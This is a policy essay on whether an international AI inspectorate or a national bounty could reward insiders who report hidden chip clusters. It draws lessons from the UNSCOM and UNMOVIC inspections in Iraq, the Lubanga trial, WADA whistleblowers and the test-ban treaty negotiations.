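State A has the advantage at the start. It can question an informant for months and compare her story with intercepted messages, satellite images and other agents' reports, all without alerting State B. An inspectorate has fewer sources of its own and would depend on member states for much of its intelligence. Two governments might unknowingly send it the same informant's story, which would look like two independent reports. The inspectorate should ask each government whether the information came from a person, and whether that person had spoken to anyone else.

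The inspectorate's main advantage is that it can enter the building, if the treaty allows it and no government blocks the visit. Curveball had named an Iraqi site where the mobile laboratories supposedly docked. Satellite photographs showed a wall where the vehicles would have had to enter, but supporters of his story suggested it was temporary. UN inspectors visited on 9 February 2003 and found that the wall was permanent and that the warehouse was used for processing seed.

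An inspection is better at confirming a report than at disproving one. If inspectors find 1,600 chips, almost nobody will doubt that the engineer told the truth about the cluster, but if they find an empty room, B may just have moved the chips. Finding a wall that was always there is rarer but more useful as evidence against the report, because it contradicts the engineer's account.

State A might also have political reasons to believe a report. German officials and some in the CIA doubted Curveball, but Powell still used his claims in his speech. An inspectorate with members on both sides would probably face more demands for proof before it accused anyone, but it could not make a government wait for the result. The inspectors reached the warehouse four days after Powell spoke, and the invasion began the next month.

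## Whether an international inspectorate can stay neutral and protect its sources

An inspectorate's reward improves on a national bounty only if the inspectors work for neither government. State B has to trust them not to give its secrets to State A, and the engineer has to trust them not to reveal her name to State B. The UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq lost their reputation for independence in the 1990s, and the body that replaced them tried to restore it. Neither group found a good way to protect Iraqis who might have given them information.

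### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had few resources of its own. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and national governments supplied and paid most of its staff.

To learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, UNSCOM had to study the security services that hid them. On 6 January 1999, two American newspapers reported that the United States had used this work to collect information on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the information had helped it target his regime in air strikes the previous month. The newspapers' sources were in the office of the UN secretary-general, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

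The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. At UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. The Washington Post reported that the administration gave the messages about weapons to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest.

American officials replied that UN resolutions had asked states to help the inspectors with intelligence. They also blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to guard its weapons and its president. They had a point, because nobody can record only the messages about weapons on a shared radio channel. But UN employees could have sorted the messages and deleted those unrelated to weapons. One member state did the sorting instead, and it decided what the inspectors would see and what it would keep.

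Accounts differ on how much UNSCOM knew about the spying. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, alleged that the CIA had worked closely with it as early as 1992. The Washington Post reported that CIA engineers had posed as UN technicians and installed spying equipment without the knowledge of Butler, UNSCOM's chairman. Butler denied that intelligence agencies had exploited his inspections. If he did not know about the equipment, Iraq would still have had little reason to feel reassured, because he would not have been in control of his own teams.

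The revelations did not end the inspections, which Iraq had already banned in August 1998. The inspectors had left before the December air strikes. But Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and the revelations gave other governments reason to believe it. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and UNSCOM never returned to Iraq.

UNSCOM had still done its main job well. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reports an expert panel's review of UNSCOM's work for the Security Council. The panel found that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported and for the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. It concluded that the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons programmes was gone.

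An inspectorate that leaks to one side can therefore still find violations, at least for a while. But it may lose the consent of the state it inspects, and an AI inspectorate would depend on consent much more than UNSCOM did. Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions when it let the inspectors in. If China or the United States thought that AI inspectors were working for the other, that country could leave the treaty.

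### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its chairman was Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA. Blix thought UNSCOM's staff had stayed under the control of the governments that employed them, or had at least felt loyal to them, according to RFE/RL's *Hans Blix Discusses UNMOVIC Organization* (2000).

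Blix's plan for the new body, which the United Nations (2000) published that April, dealt with this mainly through contracts. The UN would pay the staff, and they would come under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. He could accept experts paid by their governments only in special circumstances, and had to approve each one himself.

The plan also allowed governments to send intelligence only to Blix or to a single office, whose head would share sensitive material with people Blix had named. Intelligence was to flow "one-way only", so UNMOVIC could receive secrets from governments but not give them its findings from Iraq in return.

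An informant benefits a good deal when fewer officials read her report. Suppose that each official who reads the engineer's report has a 1% chance of leaking it to State B, and that any leak leads to her arrest. The chance of a leak is 18% if 20 officials read it and 5% if five do. In the earlier model of her decision, prison was as bad as losing $20 million, so cutting the number of readers from 20 to five is worth about $2.7 million to her. If the inspectorate let 20 officials read the report, it would have to raise the reward by even more than that to compensate her, because she might never receive the money.

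The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would send every report to both the US and Chinese governments. It would be better if governments learned of a report only when inspectors were ready to act on it.

Even under a one-way rule, inspectors can reveal a source by requesting information. UNMOVIC could tell governments what kinds of information it would find useful. If the engineer gives inspectors an address and they ask State A for satellite images of it, State A learns that somebody has probably reported the site. The inspectors could instead buy commercial images, which Blix noted were available by 2002, and order pictures of 50 unrelated buildings at the same time.

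#### Who paid for it

The Amorim panel had also asked for long-term, independent funding. UNMOVIC got this funding from a small share of Iraq's oil exports under a UN programme, according to its *Basic facts* (2002). Member states therefore could not pressure the inspectors by paying late.

This arrangement would be hard to copy, because the UN controlled Iraq's oil revenue only as a result of sanctions. An AI inspectorate would normally depend on contributions from the states it inspected. A small levy on every new AI chip, paid by manufacturers directly to the inspectorate, might give it similar independence, though the few countries that host chip factories could still stop the payments.

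#### Whether the changes worked

UNMOVIC began inspections in Iraq in November 2002. Three months later it had 202 staff there from 60 countries and, apart from the aircrews, nearly all were UN employees. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) counted more than 550 inspections, all without notice, and found no convincing evidence that Iraq had known of any in advance. This suggests that the new secrecy rules worked, at least against Iraq.

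Iraq also never refused UNMOVIC access to a site, whereas it had often refused UNSCOM, Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*. He thought that national pride explained some of the earlier obstruction, and had told his inspectors not to humiliate or provoke the Iraqis. But the reforms probably explain only part of the improvement, because the United States was preparing to invade. Blix acknowledged that Iraq had not allowed inspections until the threats became very strong. Iraqi officials still occasionally accused his staff of spying.

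UNMOVIC also still depended on governments for some of its best information. About a dozen countries gave it intelligence, American pilots flew its U-2, and French pilots flew a Mirage surveillance plane for it. The governments flying the planes could presumably look at the photographs, so they could learn from helping the inspectors despite the one-way rule, which could control only what inspectors told governments.

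Independence also meant losing experience. By April 2000, about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those still on government contracts had to compete for the new UN posts. An AI inspectorate might find it harder to recruit independent experts, because so few people understand how an operator could fake a log of what its chips had computed. Most of them work for the companies and governments it would inspect, and some would want to go back. The inspectorate could bar them from inspecting a former employer and make them wait before joining a new one, but strict rules would leave it with fewer experts.

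### Interviews with Iraqi scientists

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441*, adopted on 8 November 2002, gave inspectors the power closest to what an AI inspectorate would need. Iraq had to let them interview anyone they wished, in private and in a place of their choosing. The inspectors could also hold interviews outside Iraq and help interviewees and their families travel. Iraq also had to name everyone who had ever worked on its banned weapons programmes.

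The United States had proposed the interviews abroad. Its draft would have excluded Iraqi observers from them, according to a letter to senators published by the Institute for Science and International Security (2002). The final text let the inspectors decide whether to exclude the observers.

Blix did not want to use the power to take people abroad, though he refused to rule it out. He explained in PBS NewsHour's *Hans Blix Responding to Iraq* that an Iraqi scientist's family could be much larger than an American one, and that the government might punish any relatives who stayed behind. It would probably also find out where the scientist had worked and destroy whatever was there before inspectors arrived. A scientist who left might also ask for asylum, which the UN could not grant.

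These are serious objections, and two of them would apply equally to the engineer in State B. If she suddenly left for an interview abroad, State B would know which building to clear of evidence. Inspectors would do better to secure the site before she left. Resolution 1441 let inspectors in Iraq do this by freezing a site and stopping all traffic in and out. Blix's worry about relatives is harder to answer, since no treaty could move everyone State B might hurt to safety.

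#### The American offer of residence

To solve the asylum problem, Senators Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter introduced a bill in October 2002 to admit up to 500 Iraqi weapons scientists with their families, and the Senate passed it by voice vote just before adjourning for the year, according to Fox News' *Bill Gives Iraq Scientists Safe Haven*. The House did not act, so the senators had to start again.

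The Senate passed a new version on 20 March 2003. The Scientist's *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* (2003) noted that this was one day after the American attack on Iraq began. The inspectors had already left on 18 March. The bill then went to a House committee and never became law.

The terms of the US Congress's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* would have been awkward for the UN even if it had passed in time. A scientist had to be willing to tell the US government what he knew and to answer all its later requests for information, but he only had to be someone who "may be willing" to tell the inspectors. He also had to give up most of his rights to fight deportation until the attorney general chose to make him a permanent resident.

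The bill met one of Blix's objections by letting the attorney general admit parents and other relatives as well as a spouse and children. But a scientist who began as a confidential UN source would have become an American one, dependent on American officials for permission to stay. The engineer in State B would face the same problem if State A were the only country willing to take her. State B could then say, with some justification, that the inspectorate was recruiting for State A.

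#### How many people talked

UNMOVIC first asked 28 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and none agreed. In January 2003, Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept. Three changed their minds just before Blix's next visit, which suggests that the government had a large influence on their decisions. By the time the inspectors left in March, they had held 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). None took place abroad, and at the end of February UNMOVIC was still working out how to arrange an interview outside Iraq.

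A joint press statement from January 2003 (IAEA, 2003) describes two Iraqis who would not speak to UNMOVIC without a witness, and another who refused to meet the IAEA alone but talked when an Iraqi official was present. The government may have ordered them to refuse, but they also had a good reason to want a witness. If inspectors raided a hidden site a week after meeting a scientist alone, the government might blame him whatever he had said. An official who sat in on the meeting could confirm that he had given nothing away.

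Refusals on this scale would badly weaken the interview scheme for AI staff. In the earlier example, monthly interviews with a random 10% of 1,000 staff had about an 80% chance of reaching at least one of the 15 who knew about the forbidden run. If only 14 in every 54 people agreed to a private meeting, as in Iraq, the chance would fall to about 33%, or lower if the 15 were especially likely to refuse.

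A treaty could fix much of this by requiring people to attend interviews but allowing them to stay silent. State B could then not claim that its staff had all declined voluntarily, and employees would need no excuse for going. Because UNMOVIC asked for particular people, accepting could make someone look disloyal.

Iraq's first list of names was also incomplete, leaving out people who had appeared in its own earlier declarations. Blix later said Iraq had given him 400 names when his staff already had more. Iraq eventually handed over 31 lists, five of which included people who had handled or destroyed banned material. Some of these people had helped to destroy anthrax, but the inspectors left before interviewing them.

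After the invasion, American searchers found no stockpiles of the weapons they sought. So UNMOVIC probably did not miss a hidden arsenal for lack of interviews, but it may have missed evidence that Iraq had destroyed one. Blix thought that interviews would have been the most promising line of inquiry if inspections had continued, because even if Iraq destroyed its records, some of the people who had taken part could still be questioned. State B might likewise need credible insiders to show that it had shut down a forbidden project. It would gain little from their testimony if it had spent years teaching its staff not to talk to inspectors alone.

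### Iran's complaint about its scientists

Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers whom officials or news reports linked to the country's nuclear programme. Iran blamed Israel and suggested that the killers had found their targets through UN sanctions lists and the IAEA, whose inspectors had interviewed Iranian scientists. In June 2025, Iranian media claimed that documents obtained from Israel proved that the agency had supplied names.

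No independent evidence confirmed that claim at the time, and Israel had other ways to identify the scientists. The Security Council published the names of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi in a 2007 sanctions resolution, and Israel stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. A bomb wounded Abbasi in 2010, and an Israeli strike killed him in June 2025. Fakhrizadeh was shot dead in 2020. Iran had never allowed the IAEA to interview him, so an interview cannot have exposed him.

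This does not rule out a leak from the agency, but it shows that Israel did not need one and that an international body can endanger people by openly naming them.

Whether or not Iran's suspicion was justified, the dispute over names gave it another public reason to keep inspectors out. Israel killed more than ten nuclear scientists in its attacks of June 2025, and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA early the next month, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but UN sanctions returned later that month. In November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran then declared the Cairo agreement over. The bombing and the sanctions would probably have damaged cooperation even without the dispute over names.

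An AI inspectorate's list of 1,000 staff would create a similar danger. It would show State A's intelligence service whom to recruit, and in a war it could become a list of targets. State B would have good reason to resist handing it over even if State B had no forbidden project.

The inspectors do not need to take the list home. B could keep it on a computer in the secure interview building, under seals from both sides, and the inspectors could draw staff numbers at random during visits. They could still check the list against published papers there. They could not study the names at leisure or ask other governments about them, but B would fear those uses most.

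### Protecting witnesses without a police force

An AI inspectorate would have no territory of its own, and neither does the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes. If a witness has to leave her country, the court must find a government to take her. Only a minority of its member states have signed standing agreements to accept witnesses, and the court cannot make the others help.

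The International Criminal Court's first trial showed how a lack of protection for local witnesses can also spoil evidence. In 2012 the court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting and using child soldiers. The prosecution's investigators had no field office in Congo until 2006, and people in the town of Bunia assumed that any foreigner was from the court, so meeting the investigators could endanger a witness. The prosecution therefore used seven local intermediaries to reach about half of its witnesses, according to Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice's *Lubanga Judgment* (2012).

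The judges suspected that three of these intermediaries had encouraged witnesses to lie. One was also working for Congolese intelligence, although the Congolese government had asked the court to investigate. The first witness withdrew his testimony and said that an intermediary had told him what to say. The judges rejected the evidence of all but one of the alleged former child soldiers called by the prosecution. They still convicted Lubanga, and the prosecutor later said that the judges had relied on witnesses who had not dealt with the intermediaries, according to International Justice Monitor.

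An AI inspectorate might be tempted to use intermediaries too, such as a former colleague of the engineer who now lives abroad. A payment would make this riskier, because the intermediary could ask for a share and coach the engineer to say whatever would earn the payment. The inspectorate should deal with her directly before it pays anyone, and should never employ an intermediary who also works for a government.

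#### When protection prevents checking

Investigators in the Lubanga case had simple ways to test a witness's story, such as asking his family how old he was or asking his school for its records. They mostly did neither, because neighbours could have learned from a visit that he was helping the court. The head of the investigation thought that being recognised by relatives and neighbours was a greater danger to witnesses than the armed groups were. The judges accepted that conditions were hard but found that the failure to check the children's histories had significantly weakened the evidence.

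The inspectors would face the same conflict if they asked State B for one electrician's employment record. They could reduce the danger by asking for the records of every electrician at several sites. Their task would also be easier than the ICC's because they would need to establish only whether 1,600 chips were in a building, not the witness's age or history, which would hardly matter once they found the chips.

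That difference could also protect her identity. The Lubanga trial stopped for three months in 2010 because the prosecution would not immediately obey an order to disclose an intermediary's identity. The judges had good reason to insist, since a defendant must be able to challenge the evidence against him. State B would probably demand the same right if the inspectorate accused it on the engineer's word. A treaty could avoid the problem by allowing inspectors to use an insider's report only as a reason to investigate, never as proof of a violation.

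The case also shows why an inspectorate should be careful about advertising protection. Once people in Bunia knew that the court might move threatened witnesses, some saw this as a way to get free housing. As with Curveball, the offer of a new home gave people a reason to invent a story.

#### Russian informants and the anti-doping agency

Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's national anti-doping agency, began telling the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 2010 about organised doping in his country. WADA did not then have the power to investigate, and the Russian bodies that did were involved in the cheating. A WADA official eventually put Stepanov and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, in touch with a German television journalist. The couple left Russia, and the journalist's documentary appeared in December 2014, more than four years after Stepanov first approached WADA.

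WADA could not protect the whistleblower Yuliya Stepanova from other sports bodies or from hackers. In 2016 the International Olympic Committee refused to let her compete at the Rio Olympics. That August, WADA announced that someone had used her password to enter her account in its database. Anti-doping rules required her to record her whereabouts there so that drug testers could find her, and anyone hunting for her could have used the same information.

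WADA's most important Russian informant was Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run Moscow's anti-doping laboratory. He fled to the United States in 2015 and has lived there in hiding. Although his evidence helped an international body prove its case, his protection has come from the US government.

WADA has since gained the power to investigate, and it opened a confidential reporting channel in 2017. An AI inspectorate should have both from its first day. It should also keep its informants' names and locations out of any system that ordinary staff use, and store payment records separately under a number.

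### What better rules cannot repair

Most of these failures have practical remedies. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked under UN contracts and still got useful intelligence from governments. Compulsory interviews would have helped in Baghdad, as would closer supervision in Bunia, and WADA could have investigated Stepanov's report earlier if its members had given it the power. These remedies cost money and need the parties' agreement, but none requires a state to risk much for another country's citizen.

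A country that gave asylum to an engineer who reported State B might face trade sanctions or cyberattacks from B for years, and it would gain little from helping her. State A, B's rival, has a stronger reason to help, but B would distrust an inspectorate that sent all its informants there. The best hosts would be several smaller states with few ties to either rival, and the parties could pay them to reserve places for informants. Even then, a future government in one of these states might refuse to risk a dispute with a great power over one foreign engineer.

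National intelligence services lose informants too. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. So State A could promise the engineer a home more reliably than an inspectorate could, but it could not promise secrecy any more reliably. If she can get out of State B with her family before B learns of her report, A's offer is probably safer. If she has to stay, random compulsory interviews may protect her better than a secret meeting with a foreign spy, because hundreds of her colleagues will have been interviewed too.

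The inspectorate would also depend on powerful states to enforce its rights. Resolution 1441 obliged Iraq to accept private interviews, and an American army on its border gave it a strong reason to comply. Nobody could threaten the United States or China in the same way, and each can veto a Security Council resolution against itself. If either refused to let its AI staff meet inspectors, the other parties could leave the treaty but could not force it to allow the interviews.

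## Whether states would accept either arrangement

A government can accept paid informants in some ways but not others. It might sign a treaty that lets an inspectorate reward insiders. It might tolerate a rival's bounty, staying in the treaty while arresting anyone who responds to the offer. Or it might act on a paid insider's report, for example by voting for an inspection.

A treaty-body reward cannot start until states agree to it. State A could set up a national bounty without other states' agreement, but it would gain little if State B left the treaty in protest. Under either arrangement, other governments would then have to take the engineer's report about the 1,600 chips seriously enough to act on it.

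No arms treaty appears to offer informants money, so there is no direct precedent. But negotiators have argued over whether governments may use spies to check compliance with a treaty, and the record shows where they compromised.

### Satellites and spies in the 1972 missile treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States' and the Soviet Union's defences against each other's missiles without requiring either to admit inspectors. Each relied on its own national technical means, mainly satellites, while a joint commission oversaw compliance, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

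Article XII of the treaty (reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) legally protected this monitoring. Each country agreed to use its technical means in line with "generally recognized principles of international law", not to interfere with the other's monitoring, and not to impede it through deliberate concealment.

A similar article in an AI treaty would forbid State B from blinding State A's satellites or disguising a data centre's cooling equipment to hide its heat from them. It would not protect the engineer, because she is not a technical means, and B could read her messages or lock her up without breaking the article.

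The treaty was in force until the United States withdrew in 2002, and both superpowers kept recruiting each other's officials throughout. A state can evidently stay in an arms treaty while the other party pays its officials to betray it. But those payments were secret, and State B's leaders would find a publicly advertised reward harder to ignore.

### How the test ban dealt with human sources

Delegations to the 1994–1996 talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty disagreed about what "national technical means" covered, according to *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the talks by the disarmament institute Acronym. Some took the phrase to mean only satellites and sensors. Broader readings also included intercepted messages, and even whistleblowers, leaks and spies.

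China and Pakistan wanted to exclude all nationally gathered information. They objected that only a few countries could collect it, and that allowing any of it might make espionage respectable. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that it could be "subjective, selective and unreliable". The United States rejected compromises that would have given the information less weight, and called the issue a "treaty breaker". The Clinton administration feared that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would refuse to vouch for the treaty in the Senate unless they could use what they collected.

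Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, found wording that both sides could accept. Parties could use information from national technical means if they respected the principles of international law, "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States". Russia took the reference to international law to exclude espionage. The US government maintained, in a commentary available as FAS's *Article IV*, that the phrase about sovereignty added no new constraint. It gave satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations as examples of technical means, but wrote that the list was incomplete. The treaty thus left open whether a spy's information was admissible.

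The treaty is stricter about what can justify an inspection. A request must be based on the treaty's monitoring network, on "relevant technical information" that states gather by their own means, or on both. An insider's statement would hardly count as technical information, but a government with a source at a test site could use her report to decide where to point a satellite, and then submit the photographs.

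That would work less well for AI. The test ban's designers planned a network of 321 monitoring stations, and all but the smallest nuclear explosions shake the ground enough for distant instruments to detect. A cluster of 1,600 chips produces no such signal, so the engineer's report might be most of the evidence. If negotiators copied the test ban's wording into an AI treaty, inspectors might be unable to act on their best information.

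#### What China got in return

After China accepted Ramaker's wording on intelligence, it focused on the rules for approving inspections. The United States had wanted each inspection to go ahead unless the treaty's executive council voted to stop it. China and several others wanted the council to approve each one by a large majority. The dispute eventually narrowed to whether an inspection would need 26 of the council's 51 votes, a simple majority, or 30. In August 1996, the United States agreed to 30 after China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, made clear that China could not sign otherwise.

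According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, China was still not entirely satisfied but signed because it thought this was the best text available. Another safeguard that may have helped lets the council charge a state for an inspection it requested if the council finds the request frivolous or abusive. In an AI treaty, that rule would discourage State A from passing on every story its bounty attracted.

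China had in effect made a concession on where information could come from in exchange for more control over what that information could trigger. An AI treaty might include a similar bargain, in which State B lets inspectors use reports from paid insiders, but no one can enter a building without a vote that has a high threshold.

The difficulty would be acting quickly enough. Under the test ban, the accused state must hear of a request within six hours, and the council must decide within 96 hours of the request. Traces of a nuclear explosion can last that long, but State B could move its chips sooner. Officials would therefore have to start watching the exits when State A filed its request, before the council voted.

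### What China said when it signed

When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, it attached a statement, one passage of which bears directly on paid insiders. The United Nations' *Traité d'interdiction complète des essais nucléaires*, the French version of the UN's official record, includes the full text. China supported verification measures that conformed to the treaty, but firmly opposed any abuse of verification rights, including through espionage or human intelligence, that infringed its sovereignty and harmed its legitimate security interests in violation of universally accepted principles of international law.

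China was therefore objecting to abuse, and it named espionage and human intelligence as ways of committing it. It did not rule out all questioning by inspectors. A Chinese government could sign a treaty that let inspectors interview its engineers, and even pay them, without contradicting the statement, because it would have consented. An American bounty for Chinese staff, however, is close to what the statement condemns. Even if human intelligence is abusive only when it violates sovereignty, as a lawyer might argue, Beijing would surely think that an unauthorised appeal to its own engineers did so.

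Iran went further, declaring that national technical means should not be interpreted as including any information from espionage or human intelligence. It added that states should phase out even technical means as the treaty's own network came into service.

The Chinese statement is a limited guide to what Beijing would accept now. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which has 178 ratifications but cannot enter into force until all 44 named countries ratify it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes the statement only as a call for nuclear disarmament and leaves out the passage on espionage, so espionage may have mattered less to Beijing than the statement's wording suggests.

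China's complaint in 1996 was partly that other countries had better satellites and spies, which is much less true today. But its anger at the CIA in September 2026 suggests that it dislikes being spied on as much as ever. In a 2025 submission to the UN, China called the verification of nuclear disarmament "notably complex and sensitive". It wanted any new expert group to work by consensus and begin with the easier tasks. If China took the same approach to AI, it would probably leave payments to insiders until late in the process.

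### Honest states, cheats and what a refusal reveals

A state that intends to comply has a lot to gain from insiders who report violations in other countries, and fairly little to fear from its own insiders. But a mistaken report could bring inspectors to a legal laboratory, and an employee might give away trade secrets while describing it. The state's negotiators would want rules that kept these risks low.

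A state that might cheat would prefer no reward scheme, but it would look guilty if it admitted why. It could instead ask for rules that sound prudent, such as unanimous approval of inspections, prison for mistaken informants or an exemption for military sites. An honest government worried about its secrets might ask for the same rules.

This makes a refusal hard to interpret. Suppose State A thinks there is a 30% chance that State B intends to cheat, and a 90% chance that a government planning to cheat would reject the scheme. If an honest government would reject it 60% of the time, B's refusal should raise A's estimate only to 39%. If the scheme is narrow enough that an honest government would reject it only 20% of the time, a refusal should raise the estimate to 66%. A narrow scheme is easier for honest states to sign, so a refusal is stronger evidence of an intent to cheat.

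### Why equal rules expose some states more

The same reward would have different effects in a country with an open press and in one with strict secrecy laws. In the earlier example, a $5 million reward with an even chance of payment was $0.5 million too little to make the engineer in State B report, mainly because she risked prison. Suppose an engineer in an open country also values reporting at $1 million but risks only an even chance of losing a career worth $2 million. Her expected gain from the same reward is 2.5 + 1 − 1, or $2.5 million, so she reports.

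The effect on a whole team is less one-sided. Suppose each country has a secret project with 50 insiders, and a reward doubles each insider's chance of reporting.

| | Open country | Secretive country |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each insider reports, without a reward | 4% | 0.5% |
| Chance that each insider reports, with a reward | 8% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one report, without a reward | 87% | 22% |
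| Chance of at least one report, with a reward | 98% | 39% |
| Average number of reports, with a reward | 4 | 0.5 |

Each government could use these invented figures to complain. The open country could point out that it would still be far more likely to be caught if it cheated. It would also be the subject of eight times as many reports and, if mistaken reports followed the same pattern, would face many more needless inspections. The secretive country could reply that the reward raises its own chance of exposure by 17 percentage points and its rival's by only 11, since newspapers would probably have exposed the rival anyway.

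The secretive country's complaint holds only if the reward works there. If, because of fear of prison, the reward raised each insider's chance of reporting only from 0.5% to 0.6%, the chance of a report would rise by four points, to 26%. The open country would then bear most of the inconvenience and learn little about its rival. It would have good reason to insist on compulsory interviews as well as rewards, because interviews reach people who would never dare to make contact on their own. An annual limit on inspections in each country, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would reduce the open country's burden.

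The United States fits only partly into the open category. An employee of an American AI company can talk to a reporter and risk little more than her job, but someone in a classified programme may go to prison for it, as Reality Winner did. If Washington moved its largest training runs into classified facilities, its exposure would be more like China's.

National bounties add a further inequality, because only rich governments can offer $10 million for a report. The test ban treaty gives every party an equal right of verification "irrespective of their technical and financial capabilities". According to the American commentary published by FAS, that equality covers only the treaty's international measures, not the information each country collects for itself. A treaty-body reward would let small members benefit from the same informants as large ones, which should make it more attractive than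 national bounties to most of the states whose votes an inspection would need.

### Whether other governments would act on the report

In February 2026, China rejected an American accusation that it had tested a nuclear device in June 2020. The test ban treaty is not in force, but its monitoring network already operates. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, said it had detected nothing at the time with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs said this fully proved that the accusation was groundless and that the United States was looking for a pretext to resume its own tests.

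The finding was not conclusive, since the network can miss a very small explosion. But it allowed China to answer the accusation with evidence from a body that neither government controlled, and other countries had less reason to side with Washington. Something similar could happen if State A relied on an informant it had paid to accuse State B of hiding 1,600 chips. B could point out that the inspectorate had found nothing, and might add that A had paid for the claim. An honest government would want accusations to go to a body that could clear it, which is one of the better reasons for it to accept treaty-body rewards.

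A report to the inspectorate would still not force anyone to act. The test ban's technical staff may collect and analyse data but may not state whether a country has broken the treaty, so governments draw their own conclusions. An AI inspectorate might work the same way. On a council of 51 where 20 members usually backed A and 12 usually backed B, A would need 10 of the remaining 19 votes to get an inspection. Some of those 19 would trade heavily with B and welcome an excuse to abstain. They could dismiss an informant paid by A more easily than one who had gone to inspectors B had agreed to admit.

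### What governments say now

The United States currently opposes the kind of institution that would pay a treaty-body reward. In February 2026, the White House sent its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to an AI summit in India. Its *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarised part of his message as "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". The summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk thought fitted the Trump administration's approach.

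The administration followed the same approach at home. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the audits will be independent and that Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) puts the terms more bluntly, listing "police yourselves" among them. The accord is between a government and companies in its own market, and would not help another country check what those companies do.

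Other large economies have accepted some of this. The G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) reproduces a text from a G20 meeting in North Carolina that September. The text opens with AI's benefits for productivity, competitiveness and science. At the same meeting, all 20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed a non-binding American framework that advises against creating new regulatory agencies. The advice concerns domestic regulation, but governments that follow it at home may be reluctant to create an international inspectorate.

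The British government wants an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He hopes to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to win support for a "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

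None of these outlines lists whistleblowers or payments to insiders among its measures. Incident reporting comes closest, but companies usually report incidents themselves, whereas the engineer would be reporting something her employer wanted to hide. If the compact had inspectors, the independent checks Burnham proposes could give them a reason to talk to employees.

Britain and the United States are unlikely to object to rewards on principle, since both already pay some informants. The United States would probably object mainly to the inspectorate's authority over American companies, and China to a foreign government recruiting its citizens.

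States' current positions are better evidence of whether there will be an AI treaty than of whether a reward clause would cause one to fail. A US government that had agreed to let foreign inspectors into every large chip cluster would already have abandoned the position Kratsios took in India. After conceding that much, it might not find interviews and rewards much harder to accept.

### Whether states would refuse both

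A sceptic could argue that states would accept neither arrangement, because no state would give up its power to punish citizens who sell secrets or tolerate a rival that advertised for them. Governments argued for more than two years over whether satellite photographs could help to verify a test ban, and paying another country's engineers is much more provocative. Even after governments compromised on the photographs, the United States and China did not ratify the treaty.

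The sceptic's argument is convincing for a treaty that expressly allowed national bounties, since China's signing statement, Iran's declaration and Russia's reading of the test ban all suggest that such a clause would fail. But states might tolerate a bounty that the treaty does not mention, as they have stayed in arms agreements with countries they knew were bribing their officials. The argument also applies only partly to treaty-body rewards, because the Chinese and Russian objections concerned information that one country gathers without another's consent.

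Negotiators would also have to weigh how much a reward clause would improve detection against how much it might reduce the chance of getting a treaty. Suppose a treaty without rewards has a 50% chance of coming into force and would then detect 40% of violations. That gives a 20% chance that the treaty is in force and detects a given violation. If rewards raised detection to 60%, the overall chance would be higher than 20% as long as the treaty's chance of coming into force stayed above one third.

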